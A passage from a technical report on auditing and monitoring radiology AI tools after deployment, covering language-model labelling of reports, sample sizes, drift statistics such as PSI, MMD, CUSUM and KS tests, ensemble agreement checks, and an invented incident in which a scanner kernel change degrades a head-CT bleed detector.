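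In the study by Rohren and colleagues, ChatGPT missed only one bleed in the reports that radiologists checked, and none of those reports was ambiguous. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a test on more than 400 reports. GPT-4 identified 87% of the true critical findings, and 90% of the findings it identified were correct.

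Flanders and colleagues had nine language models read the reports of 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals that used another commercial bleeding detector. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed. In this sample, the best single model, Llama 3.3, recognised 85% of the reports that described a bleed, and 78% of its "bleed" labels were correct. Because of how the sample was chosen, the error rate on ordinary reports should be much lower. The studies also used models that are now old. A hospital should therefore measure the error rate of its own model on its own reports.

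A better model will not solve every problem. The two radiologists could not tell from 236 of the reports (14%) whether there was a bleed, for example because the report said only "no change". The language models had read only the report's concluding summary, so giving them the full text and the previous report might help. Asking radiologists to end each head-CT report with "acute bleed: yes" or "acute bleed: no" would probably help more. The instructions also matter, because they mentioned "intracranial" bleeding without explaining what to exclude, and the models often counted scalp bruising.

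Even a small error rate can spoil an audit when the disease is uncommon. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had the disease, and an AI tool that made no mistakes. The language model recognised every positive report but wrongly labelled 10% of the negative ones as positive. This produced 900 false labels alongside 1,000 true ones, so the perfect tool appeared to have a sensitivity of 1,000/1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the labelling error as 5%, but that would produce 69%.)

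More realistic error rates still distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a language model recognises 97% of the reports with a bleed and mislabels 2% of those without. In the head-CT example of 1,000 scans and 100 bleeds, it would label about 115 reports as bleeds, 18 of them wrongly. The tool would have flagged about 88 of the 115, giving an apparent sensitivity of 77% instead of the true 90%. If bleeds then became half as common, the apparent sensitivity would drop to 66%, which an auditor could easily mistake for drift even though neither the tool nor the language model had changed.

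Having a person check the disagreements, as the College's protocol requires, removes most of the error. In this example, that person would check about 74 of 1,000 cases.

The hospital should also keep the language model and its instructions fixed between audits. Flanders and colleagues scored the same bleeding detector against labels from different sources, using a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.57 with labels decided by a vote of all nine models and 0.52 with labels from GPT-4o alone. If a hospital switches to a new language model, it should also use that model to relabel the previous period's reports.

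Some reports may get no label. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used an openly available model to process a whole archive, and the system produced no output for 75,452 reports. Auditors should count such reports and check whether they have something in common, since long reports on badly injured patients might fail more often than short normal ones.

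### How many cases an audit needs

An audit can miss a serious decline simply because it includes too few patients with the disease. To compare sensitivity in two periods, the approximate number of diseased patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 91%, the AI's sensitivity at Derby and Burton, to 81%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2358 / 0.01, or about 185.

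| Fall in sensitivity | Diseased patients per period | Breast screens, at 8 cancers per 1,000 | Head CT scans, at 100 bleeds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% to 71% | 57 | 7,100 | 570 |
| 91% to 81% | 185 | 23,100 | 1,850 |
| 91% to 86% | 635 | 79,400 | 6,350 |

A hospital that does 500 head CT scans a week could collect 1,850 in under a month. Breast screening would take much longer. In Grampian, 17,421 women attended in just over seven months, so collecting 23,100 screens would take nearly ten months even if every image reached the AI. At the rate the live study collected usable AI results, it would take about 15 months. During that time, the weakened AI would miss about 18 more cancers than before.

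A large baseline shortens the wait. If the hospital already knew from several thousand past cancers that sensitivity was 91%, it would need only about 100 cancers, or 12,500 screens, in the later period. Hospitals with the same tool and scanner model can also pool their results, although this may make a fault at one of them harder to see.

The rate of disagreement between the AI and radiologists gives an earlier warning because it includes every scan, even those of healthy patients. In the College's example, the rate rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a review of the cases and closer monitoring. The College does not say how many cases each audit included, so it is unclear whether the rise could be due to chance.

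With 300 cases per audit, the number of disagreements rises from 9 to 24. The usual test statistic, z, is the difference between the two rates divided by the random variation expected in that difference. Here z is about 2.7, above the conventional limit of 1.96, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 140 comparisons. With 100 cases per audit, the number rises from 3 to 8 and z is about 1.6. Chance would produce such a difference about once in eight comparisons, so the department should review the eight cases but not conclude that the AI has changed.

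For this kind of comparison, the College does not require expert review of every case, as long as the department uses the same method each time. Departments can therefore use signals that don't depend on a confirmed diagnosis in the months between full audits.

### Checking subgroups

Good overall sensitivity can hide poor results for one group of patients or one type of disease. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Performance Evaluation*, set out to examine a commercial bleeding detector by patient group and by the type, location, age and size of the bleed. They used GPT-4o to extract 36 labels from 52,719 head CT reports. They refined its instructions on 400 reports and tested it on 100 more that experienced radiologists had checked. That test was small, since a type of bleed present in 5% of the 100 reports would appear only five times.

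Small numbers of cases are the main obstacle for hospitals too. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each subgroup needs 150–200 screen-detected cancers to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. They equate this to 10,000–15,000 examinations, but at eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, about 19,000–25,000 would be needed. Their study of 115,973 women included 1,132 of mixed ethnicity, of whom only 21 had cancer.

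A hospital should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance and combine several audits before drawing conclusions. Scanner model and type of disease are good first choices because the hospital can act on the results. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The College says large studies of bias are normally the manufacturer's job and encourages hospitals to contribute data to these studies.

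Even when a subgroup is too small for statistical analysis, someone should read through the missed cases. Four missed bleeds from the same scanner in a month, for example, are reason enough to call the CT department.

### What to log: lessons from PACS-AI

An audit depends on records that the hospital has to start keeping on the first day of shadow mode. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that runs AI models from different developers on a hospital's own computers. Teams at six Canadian sites have installed it. For each result, the software records the input, output, time, model version and what the clinician did with the result. Clinicians see a model's results only after the model has passed a period in shadow mode.

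For the head-CT tool, the record should include the score as well as the flag, so that staff can later work out which scans would have been flagged at a different threshold. It should also show whether the radiologist opened the AI result before signing the report. Auditors can then separate the reports for which the radiologist had opened the result from the rest, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

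Hospitals also need to record failed analyses. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 analyses (15%) failed in about six weeks in 2026, all because the study did not contain the type of heart images the model needed. PACS-AI displays the reason for each failure, so clinicians do not have to guess whether a missing result means a normal one.

The team also found that different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, processed images differently and changed the models' results. They now supply each model with ten benchmark examinations, which a hospital runs before using the model to check that its results match the developers'. This check can reveal a faulty installation, but it does not measure accuracy on local patients.

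Clinicians can rate each result in PACS-AI, and 78% of the 638 ratings collected in Montreal over 13 weeks were positive. But clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that they look more often at flagged and disputed cases. The approval rate across all reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on how clinicians would have rated the rest.

The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more useful. Clinicians cited a missed finding 41 times, a disputed measurement 33 times, and the wrong images or the wrong side of the body 19 times. A hospital could use such complaints to decide what to investigate. It could also ask clinicians to rate a small random sample of the tool's results each week to estimate how often they agree with it.

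## Detecting drift before diagnoses are confirmed

A breast-screening service may need nearly ten months to collect enough cancers to detect a ten-point fall in an AI tool's sensitivity. Between audits, a hospital can watch four signals that need no diagnosis, listed roughly in order of cost: the settings in the DICOM header, the images themselves, the AI's scores and flags, and the AI's agreement with other models. None of them measures accuracy, so an alarm justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the tool has got worse.

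Each method compares recent scans with a baseline, usually from the shadow period, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a limit. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the choice of limit to local governance meetings, so a department needs to know how large a change each limit will catch and how often it will cause a false alarm.

### DICOM header fields

Monitoring headers takes little extra work because every scan already has one. For CT, the fields below are a reasonable start. *The Protocol Genome* (Joseph, 2025), a paper about training networks on header data, lists most of them among the fields that shape an image.

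| Field | DICOM tag | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | 0008,1090 | New scanner |
| Software version | 0018,1020 | Scanner upgrade |
| Slice thickness | 0018,0050 | New protocol or a routing error |
| Reconstruction kernel | 0018,1210 | Sharper or smoother images |
| Tube voltage | 0018,0060 | Different contrast between tissues |
| Tube current | 0018,1151 | Different dose, and so different noise |

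Scanner model and software version need no statistics, since any value the hospital has not seen before should raise an alert. For slice thickness, what matters is the mix of values. A common measure of a change in the mix is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all categories, where pᵢ is the share of baseline scans in category i and qᵢ is the share of recent scans. Suppose 10% of the chest CT scans sent to a lung-nodule tool had thick slices at baseline, and 40% do now. The PSI is 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.1) for the thick-slice scans plus −0.3 × ln(0.6/0.9) for the rest, or 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and a PSI above 0.25 means it has changed a lot.

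The PSI would also be 0.54 if thick scans fell from 40% to 10%, which would probably help the tool. The rule of thumb also ignores the number of scans. Even when nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of categories and n and m are the numbers of baseline and recent scans. With ten categories, 1,000 baseline scans and 100 recent ones, that average is 0.10, so chance alone would often look like drift at a small hospital. The formula also fails when a category is empty in one period, which is another reason to use a simple alert for new values.

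Headers do not record everything that affects an image. Mackenzie and colleagues followed 26 Hologic mammography machines from 2011 to 2024 and found up to five combinations of processing settings within a single group of software versions. An alert based only on the version number would miss a change between these combinations. The field that holds the settings grew from 11 items in the oldest versions to 145 in the newest, and few people can interpret it. A program can still detect when the field's contents change, which is reason enough to call the imaging engineers.

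An ageing detector can alter images without any change in the recorded settings. Headers also contain little about how ill the patients are.

### Image statistics and learned features

A program can measure the images directly. For head CT, it could calculate the standard deviation of the pixel values in a small uniform area of each scan, which is a simple estimate of noise. A lower dose makes images noisier, so a weekly chart of noise for each scanner would show a dose change even if the header were blank or wrong. Average brightness and edge sharpness are similarly easy to measure. These statistics are easy to explain to a radiographer, but they detect only changes that affect the properties being measured.

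Learned features cover more. A neural network trained on medical images converts each scan into a list of several hundred numbers that describe its textures and shapes. Suppliers rarely give hospitals access to the features inside a commercial tool, so the hospital would have to run an openly available network instead. It can then compare old and new scans with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

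MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ are two baseline scans, y and y′ are two recent scans, and k is the similarity between any two scans on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two scans' lists of numbers and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.60 among baseline scans, 0.58 among recent scans and 0.50 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. MMD² would be close to zero if both groups came from the same distribution.

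To judge whether an MMD² of 0.18 is unusual, the program pools all the scans, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the 1,000 splits give a value of 0.18 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. This procedure, a permutation test, works with almost any measure of difference.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list MMD as effective for data with many features if the user chooses a suitable similarity function. They also warn that tests on such data may need more scans and may have less power to detect a change. Another weakness is that most of a head scan is skull and healthy brain, so a new setting that blurs a thin layer of blood might barely alter the features of the whole scan, whereas a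 harmless change in head position could alter them a lot.

Comparisons between groups are also poor at finding a single bad scan. Guan and colleagues distinguish drift from anomalies, which are individual inputs far outside the training data, such as an unreadable image. One anomaly can produce a wrong answer with high confidence without noticeably changing the weekly average. The software still needs to check each scan, as the head-CT tool does for slice thickness.

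### Flag rate and scores

Every hospital can count flags, even when the supplier does not release scores. The usual tool is a control chart for a proportion, which plots the flag rate for each period between two limits:

limits = p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the baseline rate and n is the number of scans in the period. The square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. If nothing has changed, a point falls outside these three-standard-deviation limits about once in 370 periods.

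De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that the AI's recall rate on the Grampian mammograms rose about threefold after the machines' software upgrade. To test the formula on real data, the table applies it to three of the monthly counts, assuming a baseline of 11%.

| Month | Women the AI would recall | Limits | Result |
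|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate before the upgrade | 63 of 760 (8.3%) | 7.6–14.4% | No alarm |
| Highest rate before the upgrade | 183 of 1,382 (13.2%) | 8.5–13.5% | No alarm |
| Lowest rate after the upgrade | 79 of 332 (23.8%) | 5.8–16.2% | Alarm |

Even the lowest month after the upgrade is more than seven standard deviations above the baseline. If the service had plotted one point for every 100 women instead of one per month, the chart would have had nearly an 80% chance of raising an alarm at the first point, after about nine days at that month's pace.

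However, this baseline was chosen with hindsight. The highest monthly rate before the upgrade was only just within the limit, and would have raised a false alarm if the baseline had been 10.5%. A hospital should therefore set each scanner's baseline from several months of data and check how much the rate normally varies.

#### Slow changes

A control chart judges each period separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from week to week:

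Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which week t's rate exceeds the baseline. The allowance k, usually 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit, often 5. A second sum tracks falls in the same way.

Suppose the head-CT department scans 500 patients a week and its flag rate rises from 13.5% to 15%. One standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so the control chart's upper limit is 18.1%. The chart would take about 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM gains about 0.5 a week and would take 10 or 11 weeks. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms than the control chart, about one every 465 weeks. For a sudden jump like Grampian's, the control chart is just as quick and easier to explain, so it makes sense to run both.

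#### Changes in the scores

If the tool releases its scores, the hospital can compare their whole distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|

F₀(s) is the share of baseline scans that score s or less, and F₁(s) is the same share for recent scans. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any score. With n baseline scans and m recent ones, D is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). For 1,000 baseline scans and 500 recent ones, this threshold is about 7.4 percentage points.

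The KS test can detect a shift that has not yet changed any flags, such as healthy scans scoring 0.3 instead of 0.1. But it can miss a change that the flag-rate chart would catch. If the head-CT tool's flag rate rose from 13.5% to 20% in a week, it would be well above the control chart's limit, but the gap between the score distributions at the threshold would be only 6.5 points. The KS test would not reach significance unless the gap was larger at some other score.

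*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how stable the inputs and outputs are over time and how far predictions have moved from the baseline at deployment. It adds estimates of the AI's uncertainty to help staff decide which cases to review first. Under this proposal, a person supervises the system and responds to alerts but does not check every result.

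Their example tracks the weekly scores for one scanner using Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A scanner software update came in week 6, and the divergence passed its limit in week 7. Staff paused the AI while they fixed errors in image preparation, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10. A header alert could have warned staff a week earlier, on the first scan after the update.

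A limit set for one drift measure does not apply to another. The change in slice thickness that gave a PSI of 0.54 gave a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.06, so a hospital that applied the PSI's rule of thumb to the divergence would detect no drift.

#### One monitor or one for each site?

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, tested whether a supplier serving several hospitals should pool their results. Their model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will remove all signs of the cancer. They took its predictions for patients from four data sources, treated each source as a hospital and inserted artificial drift at known points. They compared each batch of predictions with a baseline using a KS test with 1,000 random permutations. They ran 27 combinations of batch size, drift strength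 and drift duration, each 500 times.

| Monitoring scheme | Batches with drift that raised an alarm | Batches without drift that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all sites together | 55% | 93% |
| One per site, shared baseline | 90% | 65% |
| One per site, baseline from that site | 86% | 86% |
| One per site, baseline from its first live batch | 66% | 80% |
| One per site, baseline that adapts over time | 82% | 79% |

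The pooled monitor missed nearly half of the drifting batches. Separate monitors with a shared baseline caught most of them but also raised many false alarms, probably because the sites differed from the start. Separate monitors with a baseline from their own site gave the best balance, which is a good reason to keep the results of the shadow period. They still raised alarms in 14% of the batches without drift, which would be about seven false alarms a year at each site with weekly batches.

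The adaptive scheme starts with the shared baseline and gradually blends in the site's own recent data. It suits a site that has no baseline of its own, but the baseline can shift along with a slow decline and hide it. Rafael-Palou and colleagues reduce this risk by not updating the baseline when the test detects drift. The test could still miss a very slow decline, so a hospital should also compare each period with the original baseline.

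The test used only 300 patients for its simulated series, and one site contributed just 18. The artificial drift consisted of random numbers, which may be easier or harder to detect than the effect of a real scanner upgrade. The ranking of the schemes is plausible, but hospitals should not expect the same percentages.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues also calculate the share of sites that show drift at the same time, which can help a supplier find the cause. An alarm at one hospital suggests a problem with a local scanner or protocol, while simultaneous alarms at every hospital suggest a fault in an AI update.

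### Agreement with other models

The most expensive signal comes from comparing the product's results with those of other AI models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks to find bleeding, using 18,370 head CT scans from a public competition. They ran these networks alongside an FDA-cleared commercial detector on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed. Their method, the ensembled monitoring model, counts how many of the five networks give the same yes-or-no answer as the commercial product. It needs no access to the product's code or scores.

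| | Commercial detector right | Commercial detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one network gave a different result on 77% of them. But the networks also often differed from the detector when it was right, so the detector was wrong in only 35% of the disagreements.

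The other 138 errors are more worrying, because all six models made the same mistake. They make up about 5% of all scans but 23% of the detector's errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that look much like blood. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. Their counts imply that the commercial detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of those.

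Fang and colleagues proposed that the system warn the radiologist when the detector reported a bleed and no more than two of the five networks agreed, or when it reported no bleed and all five disagreed. They then compared the gain in accuracy with the share of scans that radiologists would review unnecessarily, assuming that radiologists always corrected an error after a warning.

Warnings about reported bleeds were worthwhile at every disease frequency tested. Warnings about scans reported as clear showed a net benefit only when 30% of patients had a bleed. When 5% did, the relative gain in accuracy was 0.4%, and the system would have sent 1.4% of scans for unnecessary review. Only 6.5% of Stanford's emergency head scans showed a bleed, so warnings about scans reported as clear would probably help least in the emergency department, where a triage tool is most useful.

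All of these results concern warnings about individual scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also detect drift by tracking agreement by day, week or month, but they did not test this. A hospital could do this with a standard control chart. All five networks agreed with the detector on 55% of the Stanford scans, so with 500 similar scans a week, the chart's limits would be about 7 percentage points above and below 55%.

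Such a chart could give false alarms or miss real drift. Among scans with a bleed, agreement depended mostly on the size of the bleed, so a run of patients with small bleeds would lower agreement even if the scanner and software were unchanged. A new setting that hid thin bleeds might cause all six models to miss them, leaving agreement high. The May 2026 policy brief by Fang and colleagues also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data or differed from the patients in it.

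Cost is the other obstacle. Each clinical task needs its own set of five networks and its own labelled scans, so a hospital with 20 tools for different tasks would have to maintain 100 networks. A supplier or a regional service is better placed to do this than one radiology department.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

All four signals rest on the idea that a change in the data or the outputs warns of a change in accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested three detection methods on chest X-rays, using both the arrival of COVID-19 and artificial changes. The study concluded that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether data have drifted, and that detection depends heavily on sample size and on which patient groups change. A hospital can therefore see real drift in its images while its tool works as well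 as before.

The opposite case, in which performance falls but the tool's overall output barely changes, is more dangerous. In the earlier breast-screening example, eight in every 1,000 women had cancer, and only the cancers' scores fell. Sensitivity dropped from 90% to 62%, but the flag rate hardly moved. The KS test would do little better, because the largest gap between the old and new score distributions would be about 0.3 percentage points. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the service would need scores from about 200,000 women before a gap that small became statistically significant.

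The same fall would be much easier to detect in head CT if 10% of scans showed a bleed. The gap would be 3.8 points, and detecting it would take about 1,300 scans, which the example department performs in less than three weeks. Score monitoring therefore works much better for common findings than for rare ones.

The table shows what would probably happen in five situations.

| Change | Header | Flag rate | Accuracy |
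|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner upgrade that alters only the operator's screen | Alert | Stable | Unchanged |
| Scanner upgrade that raises every score | Alert | Rises | More false alarms |
| More patients with the disease, of the same severity | No alert | Rises | Sensitivity and specificity unchanged |
| Ageing detector that hides small cancers | No alert | Almost stable | Sensitivity falls |
| Radiologists start to count old blood as a bleed | No alert | Stable | Measured sensitivity falls |

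In the last row, the definition of disease has changed while the images have stayed the same, so no test on images or scores can detect the change. A year without alarms therefore does not justify skipping an audit.

### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that most monitoring of clinical AI is manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals and suppliers to use "statistically valid" methods, meaning those with stated assumptions and known rates of false alarms and missed changes. An arbitrary limit, such as a population stability index (PSI) of 0.25, has no stated assumptions or known error rates.

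Their proposal separates two questions that drift dashboards often mix. One is whether the data have changed. The test starts from the hypothesis that the old and new distributions are identical and rejects it if the difference is too large for chance. The other is whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount, which they call τ. Here the starting hypothesis is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ and M₁ are the old and new values of a measure such as sensitivity.

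Suppose the head-CT tool found 180 of 200 bleeds at baseline and 160 of 200 in the latest audit, and the department will accept a fall in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points. The observed fall is 10 points, with a standard error of 3.5. This is strong evidence that sensitivity has fallen, because if it had not changed, chance would produce a fall this large in only about 1 in 400 audits. It is weaker evidence that the fall exceeds 5 points, because a true fall of exactly 5 would produce an observed fall of 10 or more in about 1 in 13 audits. The department can use both results to decide whether to act now or collect more cases.

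The test for changed data is less useful on its own because it has no equivalent of τ. A hospital's patients are never exactly the same from one season to the next. With 100,000 scans in each period, a gap of 0.6 percentage points would be significant in the KS test, although a gap that small would seldom matter to patients. A hospital with a lot of data should therefore also set a minimum size of change worth investigating.

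Dolin and colleagues also acknowledge that the performance test needs confirmed diagnoses, which may be late, expensive or unavailable. The test for a change in the inputs assumes that the relationship between images and disease has stayed the same, which the hospital usually cannot verify. In their scheme, a significant change in the data triggers a performance test. A hospital that could run only the tests that don't need diagnoses, and audited only after an alarm, would miss the ageing detector and the new definition of a bleed.

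#### Looking every week

Repeating a test every week, like testing many subgroups, increases the chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Using a stricter level for each test solves this problem but delays the detection of real changes.

Some statistical methods stay valid however often staff check the results. One works like a series of bets that the flag rate has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. For the head-CT tool, the bets compare a flag rate of 20% with the baseline of 13.5%. The stake starts at 1. Each flagged scan multiplies it by 0.20/0.135, or 1.48, and each unflagged scan multiplies it by 0.80/0.865, or 0.92. If the rate is still 13.5%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the rate has risen to 20%, the stake reaches 20 after about 190 scans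 on average, or less than three days.

This guarantee holds only if the baseline is right. The stake also shrinks while nothing changes, so it may be close to zero when a change comes. Staff can reset the stake at intervals, but each reset brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

For running many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is a sensible aim for a hospital because staff will stop responding if most alarms are false.

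### How many false alarms to expect

A hospital that charts five signals a week for each of 20 AI tools plots 5,200 points a year (20 × 5 × 52). With limits at three standard deviations, 0.27% of points fall outside by chance, so the hospital should expect about 14 false alarms a year. If the limits were set so that 5% of points fell outside by chance, it would expect 260.

Fourteen false alarms is manageable, but it is a best case because the formula for the limits accounts only for chance variation. Real flag rates also vary with holidays, staffing and the mix of referrals. If the true standard deviation is 30% larger than the formula's, the 14 false alarms become about 109. Separate charts for each scanner multiply the number again. The hospital should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own baseline weeks and use that figure if it is larger than the formula's.

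False alarms will also cluster. A tool's flag rate and score distribution are calculated from the same scans, so one unusual week can trigger alarms on both. Staff should investigate these alarms as one event rather than count them as independent evidence.

There are several ways to reduce the burden:

- Chart fewer signals. Two for each tool instead of five would cut the 14 false alarms to about six.
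- Widen the limits. At 3.5 standard deviations, the 5,200 points would produce two or three false alarms a year, and the upper limit for the head-CT flag rate would rise only from 18.1% to 18.8%.
- Chart low-risk tools monthly.
- For slow changes, wait for a second week outside the limits before starting a full investigation. This is less suitable for the head-CT tool, because a week of missed bleeds could do serious harm.

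For most tools, a department could start with an alert for new scanner software, a flag-rate chart for each scanner and a count of scans that produced no result. The count is useful because the other two would have missed the IT fault that kept 29% of women's images from the AI in the live Grampian study by de Vries and colleagues. Learned features and extra models can wait until the department has someone with the time and skill to interpret them.

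Before relying on a chart, staff should run it on the past year's data. They can count how often it would have raised an alarm and check whether it would have signaled a change after the last scanner upgrade that affected the AI's results.

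## Responding when monitoring raises an alarm

After an alarm, a department needs to confirm that the signal is real, judge the risk to patients, contain it, find the cause, correct it, check that the correction worked, and tell the people affected. If the tool may be missing urgent findings, containment should come first, because pausing a triage tool for a day usually does less harm than relying on a faulty one.

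In an invented case, the head-CT department has two scanners that each perform 250 head scans a week. One Monday the weekly chart shows a flag rate of 8.4% (42 flags from 500 scans), down from the usual 13.5% and below the lower limit of 8.9%. Scanner A produced 33 of the flags, which is normal, but scanner B produced only nine.

### Levels of response

The Royal College of Radiologists names three possible responses to a fall in sensitivity or a rise in disagreement: closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension. It also advises naming one person to run the monitoring and report to the clinical director. For the head-CT tool, which normally misses about five of 50 bleeds a week, the rules might look like this:

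| Level | Example trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Weekly flag rate above 18.1%, or a slow rise on the CUSUM chart | Check scan counts and image headers within two working days | Person responsible for monitoring |
| Sample more | Flag rate above 18.1% for a second week, or ten missed bleeds in a week | A radiologist reviews every flag and 100 unflagged scans | Lead radiologist for the tool |
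| Suspend | Flag rate below the lower limit (8.9% overall, 7.0% for one scanner), 12 missed bleeds in a week, or serious harm that the tool may have contributed to | Hide the tool's results for the affected scanners and prioritise scans without it | Clinical director, or the duty radiologist out of hours |

Chance alone would produce 10 or more missed bleeds about once every 41 weeks, and 12 or more about once every six years. The hospital suspends the tool immediately when the number of flags falls, because missed bleeds are more dangerous than false alarms. The duty radiologist can suspend the tool at night, but only the clinical director should restart it.

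In the example, the clinical director suspends the tool for scanner B that morning and keeps it running for scanner A. Staff learn that the lack of an alert no longer suggests a scan from scanner B is clear. Radiologists read scanner B's waiting scans first, then search the past week's reports. They find 24 bleeds. The tool missed 16 of them, compared with the two or three it would have missed at its usual sensitivity. Radiologists had reported 13 of the missed bleeds within an hour because the emergency doctors had asked for urgent readings. The other three patients waited more than four hours, and one got worse in that time.

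Before anyone changes a setting, staff should save the tool's scores and logs and the scanner's raw data. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities (European Commission, *Article 73*). Hospitals would be wise to follow a similar rule.

### Finding the cause

Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis. They describe a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital. Researchers traced the failure to differences in intensive care admission policies, which no check of the software would have found.

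Staff should rule out a data-feed fault first, because missing scans can distort every other figure.

| Possible cause | Records that settle it | Finding in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed or routing fault | Eligible scans in the archive compared with AI results; rejection messages; routing rules | 500 scans, 498 results and two rejections, as usual |
| Scanner or protocol change | DICOM headers for each scanner; engineers' service log | Softer reconstruction kernel on scanner B since the previous Monday |
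| AI version change | Version and threshold stored with each result; scores on a fixed set of scans | No change |
| Change in patients | Share of scans with a reported bleed; ages and sources of referral | 24 bleeds in 250 scans on scanner B, as usual |
| Change in clinicians' behaviour | Blind rereading of a sample; log of who opened the AI result; referral guidelines | No change in referrals, and reporting habits cannot affect flags |

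Reporting habits matter more when the alarm comes from the disagreement rate, because radiologists may have changed what they report or started to rely on the tool.

The version check should include any other software that feeds the tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's surgical risk score sets the alert threshold for a separate ward monitor. The supplier recalibrates the risk score, making it more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward monitor may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

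Staff should finish the list even after they find a likely cause, because two changes can happen in the same week. The date of the kernel change fits, but staff confirm it as the cause by reconstructing the 24 scans with the old kernel and running the tool again. The tool now flags 22 instead of eight, so the kernel explains the difference.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy here is to change the scanner's output and keep the AI software as it is. Scanner B makes two sets of images from each scan, one with the new kernel for radiologists and one with the old kernel for the tool. The department tests this arrangement in shadow mode for two weeks. The tool flags 66 of 500 scans (13.2%) and finds 43 of 48 bleeds, so the clinical director ends the suspension.

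This would not work if the hospital had bought a scanner that could not reproduce the old images. The other remedies differ in speed and in who may lawfully carry them out:

| Remedy | Speed | Evidence needed | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Days to weeks | Scores for diseased and healthy patients under the new setting, with a separate set of scans for testing | Manufacturer; the hospital only within the range the instructions allow |
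| Restricted use | Same day | Signs that the problem affects only certain scanners or patients | Hospital |
| Retraining | Usually months | New labelled scans and a full accuracy test | Manufacturer, with a new authorisation or under a PCCP where the law requires it |
| Replacement | Months | Local testing and a shadow period for the new product | Hospital, using a lawfully marketed product |
| Withdrawal | Same day | Reasonable suspicion of serious risk | Hospital for its own use; manufacturer or regulator for the whole market |

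Changing the threshold is quick, and it worked in Grampian, but it cannot restore signs of disease that a new setting has removed from the image.

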